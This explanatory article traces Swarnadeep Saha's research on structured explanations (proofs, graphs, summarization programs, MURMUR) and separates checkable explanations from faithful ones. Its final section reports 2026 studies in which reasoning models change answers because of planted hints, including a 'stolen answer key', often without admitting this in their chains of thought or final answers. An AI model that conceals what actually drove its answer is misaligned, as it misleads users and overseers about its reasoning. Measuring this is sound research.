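# Swarnadeep Saha's case for structured explanations of AI reasoning

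## Saha's claim and the kinds of explanation it compares

Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, often give an answer without explaining how they reached it. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have tried several ways of getting an explanation along with the answer. Swarnadeep Saha worked on this problem as a doctoral student under Mohit Bansal at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) from 2019 to 2024, according to Saha's curriculum vitae. Several systems that Saha and colleagues built in those years explain an answer with a proof, a graph or a small program, where other systems would write a few sentences.

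Together, the papers argue for explanations with a defined form. Such explanations are easier to check for errors than ordinary prose because the form gives a program or a reader something definite to test. They can also be more faithful, meaning they can report the process that actually produced the answer rather than just a plausible story about it. These two claims need different evidence. Anyone who has the explanation can try to check it for errors, but its faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model, and even a tidy proof may have had nothing to do with the answer that came with it.

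### One question, three explanations

*EXPLAGRAPHS* (Saha, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) sorts the explanations in earlier datasets into extractive rationales, free-form text and structured explanations. A toy example from *PROVER* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference. It has one fact, "Robin is a bird", and one rule, "All birds can fly". We can add an irrelevant fact, "Robin is small", and ask a model whether Robin can fly.

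An extractive rationale highlights parts of the input. For this question, the model would mark "Robin is a bird" and "All birds can fly" but not "Robin is small". The reader learns which sentences matter but has to work out how they fit together. This is easy with two sentences, but it can take most of the effort of understanding the answer when the input is a page of rules.

A free-text rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences, such as "Robin is a bird, and birds can fly, so Robin can fly too." It has no restrictions on form, length, order or vocabulary, and the model can add knowledge that isn't in the input. Chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, is also a free-text rationale. Large models write such rationales fluently. A conference tutorial by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Explanation in the Era of Large Language Models*, cites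 work in which people sometimes preferred the models' explanations to human-written ones.

A structured explanation of the same answer could be a graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by arrows (edges). One node stands for the fact "Robin is a bird" and another for the rule "All birds can fly". An arrow from the fact to the rule means that applying the rule to the fact yields "Robin can fly". In the format Saha and colleagues use for PRover, the system behind this example, an arrow may run from a fact to a rule or from one rule to another, but never to a fact.

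Besides graphs, the ExplaGraphs paper counts chains of facts and semi-structured text, such as templates with slots to fill, as structured explanations. Zhu and colleagues trace the study of how explanations are built back to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948.

### Plausible, correct, checkable, faithful

An explanation can have any one of these four qualities and lack some of the others. People use all four words to praise explanations, and it is easy to confuse them.

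Zhu and colleagues define a plausible explanation as one that its audience can understand and finds convincing. "Robin can fly because Robin has wings" is plausible to almost anyone, even though the input contains nothing about wings and no rule connects wings with flying.

To be correct, an explanation must have steps that make sense and together support the answer. In the ExplaGraphs paper, Saha and colleagues split this into two requirements. Structural correctness means the graph follows the rules of form, for example that all its parts are connected. Semantic correctness means each step is coherent and the whole graph leads to the stated answer and to no other. A graph can meet both requirements and still contain false claims. The graphs deal with debate topics, and the reader has to take every subjective claim in them as given, then judge whether the conclusion follows.

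An explanation is checkable if someone can test it for errors, either with a program or by following stated criteria. A checkable explanation can still fail the test, because checkability depends on the format and the procedure. Suppose a model draws an arrow from "Robin is small" to "All birds can fly". The graph is wrong, even though it follows PRover's rules of form because the arrow runs from a fact to a rule. A program can find the mistake by comparing the graph with the dataset's reference proof, usually called the gold proof.

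People make the same kind of mistake. When crowdworkers wrote the ExplaGraphs graphs, the website let them submit only graphs that met the rules of form. Other workers then saw each graph and the belief under debate, but not the original argument, and tried to infer whether the graph supported or opposed the belief. Only 67% of the graphs passed in the first round. The other third met the rules of form but still failed as explanations. Two rounds of repair raised the share of good graphs to 90%. The workers' check was slower than the automated one, but it still counts as checking because it followed written criteria and found errors.

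Zhu and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. Such an explanation can still contain bad reasoning. If a model has learned the false rule that small things fly, then "Robin can fly because Robin is small" is an accurate report of a poor inference. For someone trying to repair the model, that report is more useful than a correct proof that played no part in the answer. The tutorial also warns that the plausible explanations large language models write are not necessarily faithful to how the models work internally.

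PRover's design shows how a proof can pass every check and still be unfaithful. The system has three parts on top of one shared language model. One outputs true or false, another selects the facts and rules that belong in the proof, and the third draws the arrows. Training adjusts all three together, but the part that outputs true or false does not take the finished proof as input.

In an invented example, the answering part has learned a shortcut from training data in which statements with the word "can" were nearly always true. Asked whether Robin can fly, it outputs "true" because the statement contains "can". The other two parts select "Robin is a bird" and "All birds can fly" and draw the arrow between them. The resulting proof is well formed and matches the gold proof, but it had no role in the answer. Replacing the rule with "All birds can swim" would expose the problem, because nothing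 would then support the claim that Robin can fly. A model that relied on the proof would change its answer to "false", while the model with the shortcut would still answer "true".

Shortcuts like this were a known problem when Saha began. In the ExplaGraphs paper, Saha and colleagues give them as a reason for asking models to produce explanations, since a model can do well on multiple-choice questions by exploiting statistical quirks in the data. In the PRover experiments, they found that when the proof was exactly right, the answer was almost always right too. This consistency is what one would see if the answers came from the proofs, but also if separate parts of a well-trained model each did their own job well. They mention the obvious alternative, making the answering part depend on the proof, but leave it as another possible design.

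A model generates a post-hoc explanation after it has chosen the answer, so the explanation cannot have guided the choice. If the model generates the explanation first, the answer can depend on it, but does not have to. Some of Saha's later systems go further and run the explanation as a program, so that its steps produce the output.

### Why graphs

In the ExplaGraphs task, a model takes a belief and an argument on a debate topic and predicts whether the argument supports or counters the belief. It must also produce a graph that explains the prediction. The nodes are short phrases, some from the text and some from common sense, and each arrow is labeled with a relation such as "causes" or "desires". Saha and colleagues give three reasons for choosing graphs, each favoring them over a different kind of explanation.

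Chains of facts are too simple to represent many explanations. One of the graphs, on whether to ban factory farming, includes the steps that factory farming causes food and that millions desire food. Both arrows end at the node "food", in what the paper calls a V-structure. In a chain, each fact leads only to the next, so two facts that meet at one point do not fit unless the writer repeats something. About 59% of the graphs in the dataset are not simple chains. Some of that may be due to the instructions, which required at least two phrases from the belief and two from the argument in one connected graph.

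Saha objects to free text because it can't be constrained. With a graph, the designer of a task can require every node to connect to the rest and forbid any path of arrows that leads back to its start. The paper gives the example of two steps, one stating that vegans are the opposite of meat eaters and the other that meat eaters are the opposite of vegans. They form a loop, and the second adds nothing. A program can find that loop immediately, and the website ran such checks in the browser while people were still writing. A paragraph can contain the same circular reasoning, but no comparably simple program can detect it. The rules that keep bad graphs out of the dataset can also be used later to score the graphs that models draw.

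Highlights and templates, by contrast, are too rigid. Highlights can only mark words already in the text. In one example, the reader needs to know that children are still developing and so are not ready for an important decision like cosmetic surgery. Such knowledge is often missing from the text. In 79% of the graphs, at least one node appears in neither the belief nor the argument. The graphs also have limits, since a phrase may have at most three words and the relations come from a fixed list.

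Little of this counts against prose. Ordinary sentences can describe two causes that meet, and they can bring in outside knowledge as easily as a graph can. Only the point about constraints separates graphs from free-text rationales, the most important rival now that language models write them so readily, and that point is about checking. None of the three reasons addresses faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. The paper's introduction comes closer, with the suggestion that structured explanations can lay out "the reasoning structures of the model". But some of the models in the same paper pick a side first and draw the graph afterwards, so the graph cannot show the reasoning that led to the choice.

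A year before ExplaGraphs, Saha and colleagues remarked in the closing discussion of the PRover paper that graphs are easier to evaluate than free-form text and allow explicit modelling of causality. They did not test this, since the paper has no free-text explanations to compare with the proofs. That graphs are easier to evaluate is hard to dispute for PRover's own task, because nearly every node in a proof is one of the facts or rules in the input, so a program can compare the predicted proof with the gold proof node by node and arrow by arrow.

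Two good free-text explanations, by contrast, may share very few words. The ExplaGraphs paper notes that BLEU and ROUGE, standard automatic scores based on overlapping words, had agreed poorly with human judgement in earlier studies of such explanations.

The advantage shrinks when the content is open-ended. A commonsense graph can be drawn correctly in many ways, and two people may name the same concept differently. For ExplaGraphs, Saha and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate whether a graph made sense, but they also kept human reviewers because they did not consider the estimate a replacement. A graph's form was still easy to check, but its meaning was nearly as hard to check as that of prose. Reviewers could at least point to the specific arrow that was wrong.

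### The order of the work

Saha's full case is spread across the doctoral papers, most of which Saha sorts into five topics on the *Research* page of a personal website.

The oldest topic is deductive reasoning. PRover (2020) and its successor multiPRover (2021) generate proofs from facts and rules in English. The next topic is structured reasoning over implicit knowledge, which includes ExplaGraphs (2021) and a 2022 paper on getting language models to generate explanation graphs. The third is attributable generative reasoning, which includes two 2023 papers that build text out of small named operations. Summarization Programs builds summaries this way, and MURMUR builds descriptions of structured data such as tables.

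The next topic, evaluation of large language models, includes ReCEval (2023), a method for scoring chains of reasoning, and Branch-Solve-Merge (2024), a method for improving how models judge and write text. The remaining topic is reasoning and planning in multi-agent systems. It starts with a 2023 paper on whether a language model's explanations can teach a weaker model and continues with several 2024 papers on models that work together. The topics overlap in time, and three of them include papers from 2023. A 2022 study of whether hard examples are also harder to explain doesn't fit any of the five topics.

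Bansal co-authored every doctoral paper on the page. Saha is first author of all six papers in the three older topics, but colleagues led some of the later ones, including ReCEval (Archiki Prasad) and ReConcile (Justin Chih-Yao Chen), a 2024 paper about discussion among different models. MURMUR and Branch-Solve-Merge grew out of internships at Meta, which Saha joined as a research scientist in 2024, according to Bansal's page at the UNC Department of Computer Science.

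Saha's dissertation is titled "Interpretable, Modular, and Structured Multi-step Reasoning over Natural Language", according to the programme of the UNC Department of Computer Science's *Doctoral Hooding Ceremony* (2024). Those adjectives suit the proofs, graphs and programs of 2020 to 2023 well. But in describing the work near the end of the doctorate on the website's *About Me* page, Saha expresses an interest in language agents that can carry out complex, multi-step reasoning, and does not present explanation as a goal in its own right.

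## Proofs and graphs that can be checked for form

PRover takes facts and rules in plain English, determines whether a statement follows from them, and generates a proof. The task comes from Peter Clark and colleagues, whose 2020 system RuleTakers gave only a true-or-false answer. Older reasoning programs could supply proofs, but someone first had to translate the English into logical notation, which is slow and error-prone. PRover works directly from the English, but no logic engine guarantees its proofs.

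### A two-step proof

One rule set that Saha and colleagues used for testing describes an electric circuit. The facts are that the circuit has a battery and a bell and that the switch is on. The question is whether current runs through the circuit.

Under the rules, current runs through any circuit that is both powered and complete. A circuit with a battery is powered, and this one has a battery. A circuit with a switch is complete if the switch is on, and a circuit without a switch is always complete. The facts include that the switch is on, but not that the circuit has the switch. The task treats any statement that can't be derived as false, a convention known as negation as failure, so this circuit counts as having no switch and is complete. The current therefore runs, and the answer is "true".

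As a graph, this proof has five nodes: the battery fact, a special node for negation as failure, and three rules. One arrow runs from the battery fact to the battery rule, and another runs from the special node to the no-switch rule. Both of those rules point to the rule about current. PRover got the answer and the proof right.

### How PRover draws the graph

The shared encoder is RoBERTa, a language model with about 355 million parameters. It reads the facts, rules and question as one text and turns each word into a list of numbers. The answer module outputs true or false based on a summary of the whole text. The node module averages the numbers for each sentence and estimates the probability that the sentence belongs in the proof. The edge module estimates the probability of an arrow from the first sentence to the second for every ordered pair. Its input includes the difference between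 the two sentences' numbers, which changes sign when the order flips, so it can distinguish the two directions.

Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

L = L(answer) + L(nodes) + L(edges)

Each penalty is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the module gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training skips arrows that can never occur, such as one from a rule to a fact. The sum contains no term for agreement between the answer and the proof.

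After training, PRover keeps the nodes that the node module selected and passes the arrow probabilities to an integer linear program, a standard method for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices under constraints. An arrow with probability p adds p to the score if the program includes it and 1 − p if the program leaves it out. The program maximizes the total score under the constraints that no arrow ends at a fact and that the graph is in one piece. Without constraints, it would keep every arrow with a probability above 0.5. The test for whether the graph is in one piece works like water flowing through pipes. One node receives as many units of water as there are nodes, and each node can drain one unit, so all the water drains only if every node is connected to the rest.

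Suppose the edge module gives 0.9 to three of the arrows in the circuit proof but only 0.4 to the arrow from the no-switch rule to the rule about current. Without the connectivity constraint, the program would drop that arrow and disconnect two nodes from the rest. With the constraint, it has to join the two pieces, so it keeps the arrow, which lowers the score by only 0.2, and produces the correct proof. If the edge module had given 0.45 to a wrong arrow, say from the no-switch rule to the battery rule, the program would have chosen that one instead. The graph would still be connected but would contain a bad inference, because the constraints test the form of the proof and don't depend on what the sentences mean.

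PRover rarely needed the connectivity constraint. Without it, only 57 proofs were disconnected in a test set of 20,192 questions. Skipping impossible arrows during training helped more. When Saha and colleagues included those arrows in training, the share of exactly correct proofs fell from 87.1% to 82.9%.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

The main test has questions that need up to five steps of reasoning. A proof counts as exact only if every node and arrow matches a gold proof.

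| Depth | Questions | Correct answers | Exact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lookup) | 6,299 | 100% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 4,434 | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| 2 | 2,915 | 98.8% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 2,396 | 99.1% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 2,134 | 98.8% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 2,003 | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| All | 20,192 | 99.3% | 87.1% |

Answer accuracy barely changes with depth, but the proofs get much worse. At depth 5, about 34% of the questions got a right answer with a proof that matched none of those in the dataset. Alternative proofs can hardly explain this, because the dataset lists every possible proof for each question.

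Most of these proofs were nearly correct. Saha and colleagues report that, on average, PRover correctly drew six of the seven arrows in a depth-5 proof. Its most common error in choosing nodes was leaving some out. Exact matching is a harsh standard, since a reader could learn a good deal from a proof with one arrow missing, but one missing rule can leave a conclusion unsupported.

Their other reply is that a correct proof almost always came with a correct answer. At depth 5 this was nearly certain, since 99.3% of all answers were correct. The rule sets about birds and circuits are a better test, because PRover had not trained on them and made more mistakes. It got 86.5% of those answers and 80.7% of the proofs right. If the two kinds of mistake were independent, it would have got both right on about 70% of the questions. It got both right on 80.5%. Answers and proofs clearly tend to be right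 together, but this may be because some questions are easier for every module.

Other results in the paper suggest that the answers don't depend on the proofs. Without the edge module, answer accuracy was 99.4%. Without either proof module, PRover is just RuleTakers, which scored 99.2%. Training on proofs did help when the training questions were easy. After training only on lookup questions, PRover scored 15 percentage points higher than RuleTakers on the full test. Saha and colleagues credit the extra supervision from proofs, which improved the answers only by changing the encoder.

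The test that comes closest to showing what the answers depend on is in an appendix, where sentences are deleted one at a time to see whether the answer flips. For 78% of the questions without negation, the sentences that flipped PRover's answer were exactly those that appear in every gold proof. This is good evidence that the answers usually rest on the relevant sentences. But RuleTakers reached 74.5% without generating any proofs, so PRover's proofs explain little of its result. The comparison also used the gold proofs, not PRover's own, so it can't show that PRover's proofs were faithful.

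### Several proofs for one answer

A system that gives only one proof may give an uninformative one. In one example, the statement to be proved was already among the facts, and PRover gave that fact alone as its proof. Longer derivations of it existed and would have shown more about whether the system could reason. About 13% of questions in the main dataset have more than one proof, rising to 23% at depth 5.

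Always taking PRover's three best-scoring proofs works badly because most questions have only one proof and the extras are wrong. In *MULTIPROVER*, Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) built a system that generates proofs one at a time, using each to generate the next, and stops when it produces an empty graph. The order of the proofs doesn't matter, so training matches predicted proofs to gold ones to minimize the total penalty. The share of questions with a correct answer and every proof exactly right rose from 81.2% with PRover to 85.5%. Proof F1, which combines how many of the predicted proofs are right with how many of the gold proofs the system finds, rose from 84.7 to 88.7.

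Several proofs are more useful than one to a reader who wants to know how a conclusion can be justified. They don't help with faithfulness, because multiPRover also produces its answer in a separate module and doesn't indicate which of its proofs, if any, the answer relied on.

### Graphs that need common sense

PRover's proofs reuse sentences from the input. In ExplaGraphs, where the model judges whether an argument supports or counters a belief, it also has to add knowledge of its own. Each graph must follow the rules of form described earlier and have three to eight arrows.

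The rules about meaning are harder to apply. A graph must do more than restate the belief, so "factory farming desires banned" does not explain why factory farming should be banned. The graph must also lead all the way back to the belief. In the example that defends factory farming, the last arrow runs from "necessary" to "banned" with the label "not desires". The wording is awkward, but without this arrow the reader would have to guess what being necessary has to do with a ban.

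Saha and colleagues checked the crowdworkers' graphs by having three people label each one as support, counter or incorrect. If the majority label did not match the known stance, a different worker repaired the graph by adding, removing or replacing steps. The share of correct graphs rose from 67% to 81% after the first round of repair and reached 90% after the second.

The evaluation of models has three levels, and a graph has to pass each one to reach the next:

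- The model must predict the right stance, support or counter.
- A program then checks the form of the graph.
- The last level concerns meaning. People repeat the check from the data collection, and a trained model gives a cheaper estimate. Other scores measure how closely the graph resembles a human-written one and whether removing an arrow weakens the case for the stance.

The best model predicts nodes and arrows much as PRover does and uses an integer linear program to enforce the graph's form. The table compares it with T5, a general text-generating model that writes the graph as a string, and with the human-written graphs. Percentages are of the 400 test examples.

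| Source of the graph | Right stance | Also well formed | Also correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured model, graph first | 72.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| T5, graph first | 69.0% | 32.5% | 8.7% |
| T5, stance first | 87.2% | 38.7% | 10.5% |
| Human writers | 91.0% | 91.0% | 80.3% |

The structured model produced 250 graphs that had the right stance and would pass a check of form alone, but people accepted only 50 of them. It nearly doubled the share of well-formed graphs compared with T5 in the same graph-first order, but raised the share that people accepted by less than four percentage points. Many of the rejected graphs contained steps that made no sense or went against common sense. The automatic estimate of meaning was too high, at 20.0%, and agreed with the human labels only 68% of the time.

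### When the graph comes before the answer

The stance column is relevant to faithfulness. A stance-first model predicts the stance from the belief and the argument alone, then generates a graph to go with it. It was right 87.2% of the time. A graph-first model generates a graph and adds it to the text before predicting the stance. In this order, the structured model was right only 72.5% of the time, because most of its graphs were poor and its stance predictor used them. Saha and colleagues found that poor graphs also made the predictor less confident.

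Stance accuracy rose to 91.0% when human-written graphs replaced the generated ones. So the graph can improve or worsen the answer, which PRover's design doesn't allow. But the 91.0% probably overstates how much the graphs help the model reason. The people who drew them already knew the right stance and were told to make it unmistakable, so a graph could also give the answer away. A graph-first model still sees the belief and the argument, so it could partly ignore its graph rather than depend on it fully.

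### Learning from bad graphs

Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2022), in *Explanation Graph Generation via Pre-trained Language Models*, tried to teach T5 the rules of form without an integer linear program. Simply using a larger version of T5 raised the share of well-formed graphs from 38.7% to 51.0%, and the share that also passed the automatic test of meaning from 19.0% to 34.7%. The graphs that broke the rules were mostly disconnected or used too few phrases from the belief or the argument. About 6% of all the graphs contained loops.

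They then made extra training examples by altering good graphs. Replacing a phrase with a synonym gave another good graph. Removing an arrow so that the graph became disconnected, adding one that closed a loop, or swapping a relation for a wrong one gave a bad graph. They also had examples of human mistakes from drafts rejected during the original data collection. In contrastive learning, the model learns to represent a correct graph as similar to other correct ones and unlike the bad ones. This brought the share of well-formed graphs to 60.5% and the share that passed the check for meaning to 42.5%. A simpler method, which trains the model to give good graphs a higher probability than bad ones, reached 56.7% and 43.5%.

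People compared 150 pairs of well-formed graphs and preferred the simpler method's graph in 43% of cases and plain T5's in 30%. Human mistakes were the most useful bad examples for improving the graphs' meaning, perhaps because they are subtler than random damage. The gains are real, but the percentages for meaning come from the same kind of automatic test that had earlier scored graphs too highly. All these models chose the stance before producing the graph, so the better graphs were still post-hoc explanations.

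### Newer models and stricter checkers

All these scores are from models of 2020 to 2022, and current models do much better on such tasks. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) calls the five-step limit of the early rule-reasoning datasets shallow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, rate the dataset behind PRover as highly saturated, meaning that most models now score too well on it to be told apart.

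In their own test, 24 models wrote proofs in a small formal language, and a program checked every step. On the 400 problems of the basic proof-writing task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92%. Both reached 99% with a more tolerant checker, which ignores slips such as a missing bracket but still rejects bad logic, so most of their failures were errors of form rather than reasoning. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% with the strict checker and 94% with the tolerant one. In one case it explained its strategy correctly in prose but failed the formal proof because it misread how the language groups a chain of "and"s. On the hardest tasks in the set, every model tested still failed at the reasoning itself.

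Models also still produce proofs that are correct in form but not in content. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, scored form and content separately on proofs about concepts from Snomed CT, a large medical vocabulary. OpenAI's o4-mini followed the required format 83% of the time, and 93% of those proofs were valid throughout. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, followed the format 99.7% of the time, but fewer than 7% of its proofs were valid. Both tests use formal logic, where a program can decide whether a step is valid, so they can't establish how well current models would do on ExplaGraphs, where judging a step takes common sense.

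In 2026, AI systems also wrote mathematical proofs for Lean, a proof checker that verifies every inference. PRover's constraints would allow an arrow from the battery fact to a rule about switches because the arrow runs from a fact to a rule. Lean would reject the equivalent step because the fact doesn't meet the rule's condition. Lean can check the condition because someone has written the whole problem in formal notation, which PRover was built to avoid.

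Such a proof can be hard to read. Arkoudas and Batzoglou liken the final object that Lean certifies to compiled machine code. Even experienced users rarely look at it and instead work with the commands that generated it. These commands can hide the overall argument from anyone who doesn't know Lean well. A Lean proof also need not record how the model found the result. This matters little in mathematics, where a valid proof establishes the theorem however the model found it, but it matters much more when someone wants to know why a model took one side of a debate.

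## Programs that generate the text they explain

If running an explanation is the only way to get the output, the explanation must come before the output. Saha, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used this idea to summarize news articles in *Summarization Programs*, and Saha, Yu and colleagues (2022) used it to describe tables and other structured data in *MURMUR*. PRover had separate modules for the answer and the proof, but these systems use a single small program that produces the text the reader sees.

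In both papers, Saha and colleagues defend this design by criticizing chain-of-thought, in which a model writes its steps and its answer as one continuous text. Each new word can draw on everything before it, including the original question, so the third step may build on the second or bypass it. In the summarization paper, they object that no explicit chaining ties the steps to the final output, which may make the steps unfaithful. In the MURMUR paper, they make the same objection about the links between steps. A footnote there defines faithful reasoning as having "an underlying causal structure", meaning that earlier steps must cause later ones and the last step must cause the output. Neither paper tests whether chains of thought fall short of this, though the MURMUR paper cites 2022 work by Antonia Creswell and Murray Shanahan for the point.

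### A summary built as a tree

A Summarization Program has one tree for each sentence of the summary. The leaves are sentences from the article and the root is the finished summary sentence. Three modules do the work in between, each of them a language model trained for one job. In an invented example:

- Compression shortens "The city council voted on Tuesday, after six hours of debate, to close the old bridge" to "The city council voted to close the old bridge."
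- Paraphrase rewords "Engineers had discovered cracks in two of its supports" as "Engineers found that two supports had cracked."
- Fusion merges the two results into "The city council voted to close the old bridge after engineers found that two supports had cracked."

The program for this is fusion(compression(D1), paraphrase(D2)), where D1 and D2 are the article sentences. The fusion module receives only the two intermediate sentences, not the article. If the summary contains a mistake, a reader can trace it back through the tree to the step where it first appears. One of the paper's examples wrongly includes the words "on Monday", and its tree shows which operation added them.

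The training data, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with human-written summaries, came without programs. Saha and colleagues therefore designed a search, SP-Search, for programs whose output comes close to the human summary. The search handles one summary sentence at a time:

1. It starts from the four article sentences that share the most words with the summary.
2. It lists the operations the modules could perform on them, and ranks each operation by how closely its inputs already match the target sentence.
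3. It runs the best-ranked operations, keeps the best of five outputs from each, and lists new operations that use those outputs.
4. It abandons any branch whose output is no closer to the target than its inputs were, and builds trees at most two operations high.
5. The sentence closest to the target becomes the root.

On 1,000 articles, the resulting summaries scored 40.1 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words two texts share. The unaltered article sentences at the leaves scored 20.0. So the three modules can rebuild much of a human summary when the search has access to that summary, but this is not evidence that the people who wrote the summaries worked in the same way. Taller trees scored even higher, but the researchers found that this was mainly due to poor fusions of arbitrary sentences.

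Saha and colleagues then trained BART, a text-generating language model, to read an article and write a program for it, this time without a human summary as a target. A simple check tests whether the brackets balance, every name in the program exists and each module has the right number of inputs. The modules then run the program to produce the summary. In fewer than 1% of cases, none of the model's ten best programs passes, and the system uses sentences copied from the article instead.

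The program therefore determines the summary but only partly explains it. An ordinary language model writes the program, and the tree doesn't show why that model chose those article sentences or operations, or how each module works internally.

### Do the modules do what their names say?

A tree is misleading if a step labelled "compression" actually rewrites the sentence or invents a detail. Two people with experience in language processing checked for this in 20 programs from the search, with 107 operations in total. They recorded which operations each module performed and whether the output included anything the input did not support.

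| Module | Operations checked | Performed its named operation | Also shortened the text | Output not factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 28 | 98% | (its named job) | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 25 | 90% | 68% | 4% |
| Fusion | 54 | 80% | 86% | 20% |

The figures in the middle column, which measures what Saha and colleagues mean by module faithfulness, are high, but those in the other columns are less encouraging. Readers would not expect a module labeled "paraphrase" to drop information, yet it shortened the text about two times in three. Fusion is the most common operation and the least reliable. About 11 of its 54 outputs (20%) were unsupported, or roughly one for every two programs. These programs also came from the search, which could pick the best of five outputs by comparing them with the human summary. The trained model has no human summary to compare with when it writes the program,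 so the modules may well do worse.

The summaries were also poorer. On the test set, the two versions of the trained model scored 16.0 and 16.4 on ROUGE-2, against 21.3 for a BART model that writes the summary directly. They also scored lower on an automatic test of factual accuracy. On a second dataset, whose one-sentence summaries depart further from the wording of the article, the ROUGE-2 gap was wider, 12.2 against 22.3. Saha and colleagues point out that their models learned to imitate the summaries found by the search, and that the models score about 21 when judged against those summaries. Better modules and better programs from the search might close the gap, though the paper doesn't test this.

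The paper's other test measures simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Three of the paper's authors read 31 articles with the model's summaries and tried to write the program behind each summary. They then studied ten other examples with the model's actual programs and tried the same 31 again. The researchers scored each guess by running the guessed program and comparing its output with the model's summary. ROUGE-2 rose from 62.8 to 66.8. About 61% of the guesses improved and 10% got worse.

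Some of that gain could come from practice, since the subjects worked on the same articles twice and no control group repeated the task without seeing programs. The subjects also knew the system better than an ordinary user would. No group saw free-text explanations, so the result is not evidence that programs help people more than a few sentences of prose would.

### A racing table in three steps

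Summarization Programs use a language model for every operation. MURMUR replaces some of them with ordinary computer code, which makes sense for tables, where many of the steps are counting, comparing or finding a maximum. It has four parts:

- The modules are single operations. Symbolic modules are short Python functions, such as one that finds the lowest value in a column. Neural modules are prompts to OPT-175B, a large language model from Meta.
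- The grammar determines which module may follow which, according to the type of data each takes and returns. A table can yield a smaller table, a row, a number or a true-or-false value, and a row can yield a single entry.
- The value function scores possible next steps. For tables it is a small language model trained on about 1,500 correct and incorrect partial paths, and its job is to favour steps worth reporting. Averaging a racer's points is worth reporting, and adding up the years in the table is not.
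- The search extends the most promising paths one module at a time, keeps the best 20, and accepts a path when it ends in a statement that evaluates to true.

One table in the paper covers the career of the motorcycle racer Reinhold Roth. Here are five of its twelve rows, sorted by points and without the column for wins:

| Points | Team | Class | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | HB-Honda | 250cc | 1989 |
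| 4 | Yamaha | 250cc | 1982 |
| 4 | Yamaha | 250cc | 1980 |
| 3 | Yamaha | 350cc | 1979 |
| 0 | Suzuki | 500cc | 1982 |

One of MURMUR's paths runs through three modules, argmin, hop and eq. Argmin takes the table and the column "points" and returns the row with the fewest points, the one for 500cc in 1982. Hop takes that row and a column name, here "team", and returns the entry in that column, "Suzuki". Eq compares the entry with "Suzuki" and returns true, which completes the path. OPT-175B then turns the path into a sentence, such as "Reinhold Roth scored the fewest points with Suzuki."

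This is the causal structure required in the footnote. Hop can access only the table row that argmin returned, so if argmin had returned a different row, hop would have read its entry from that row.

Unlike the earlier steps, the last one is performed by a language model, which can write a false sentence even when every symbolic step is right. Suppose hop had read the year instead of the team. The path would still be valid, and a natural sentence for it would be "Roth scored the fewest points in 1982." That sentence would be false, because Roth scored four points in 1982 across two classes and only three in 1979. OPT-175B could not detect the error, because its prompt contains the table's title, its column names and the path, but not the rows. Saha and colleagues left the rows out because including them led the model to make more things up.

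Two experts judged a sample of 40 sentences about eight tables to compare MURMUR with direct prompting, in which OPT-175B generates a sentence directly from the table.

| Judgement | Direct prompting | MURMUR |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.7% | 55.0% |
| Partly correct | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Incorrect | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Ungrammatical | 12.5% | 5.0% |

The share of fully correct sentences nearly doubled, and about 95% of the correct ones involved some real computation, against 62% for direct prompting. But the share of incorrect sentences didn't change, so the whole gain came from fewer sentences that were partly right or ungrammatical. Since the Python functions compute correctly and every finished path evaluates to true, most of the remaining errors probably occur when OPT-175B puts the path into words. The value function is also neural, but its poor choices should produce dull sentences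 more often than false ones.

The experts did not judge any chain-of-thought output. The paper compares MURMUR with chain-of-thought only by a word-overlap score, on which MURMUR reached 11.2 and chain-of-thought 8.8. Four of the five models trained on 37,000 examples of the task scored higher than both, and the best scored 15.3.

MURMUR's other task is to describe a set of linked facts in prose. Every module for this task is neural, as in Saha's later Branch-Solve-Merge. One module turns each fact into a sentence and another fuses sentences in pairs. Compared with direct prompting, this cut the average number of omitted facts from 1.64 to 0.73 per description. But when annotators checked 50 individual steps, only 82% of the fact-to-sentence steps and 64% of the fusions were correct. Each step's output feeds the next, so errors carry forward just as correct facts do. In one case, the input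 gave the date on which Alvah Sabin's active years ended, and the output said Sabin played "from 1857-03-03 to 1857-03-03".

### Do chains of thought state what caused the answer?

Saha and colleagues criticized free text before the wide use of reasoning models, which are specially trained to write long chains of thought. Researchers have since measured what the two papers assumed.

In the usual test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint was very likely the cause, and the chain of thought ought to mention it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,276 switches. The chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

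How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the private reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who sees only the answer would usually see no mention of the hint. These figures are uncertain. A second method of classifying the same reasoning texts put the overall rate at 82.6%, and Young notes that the hints were more explicit than in earlier work, which may have made models more likely to mention them.

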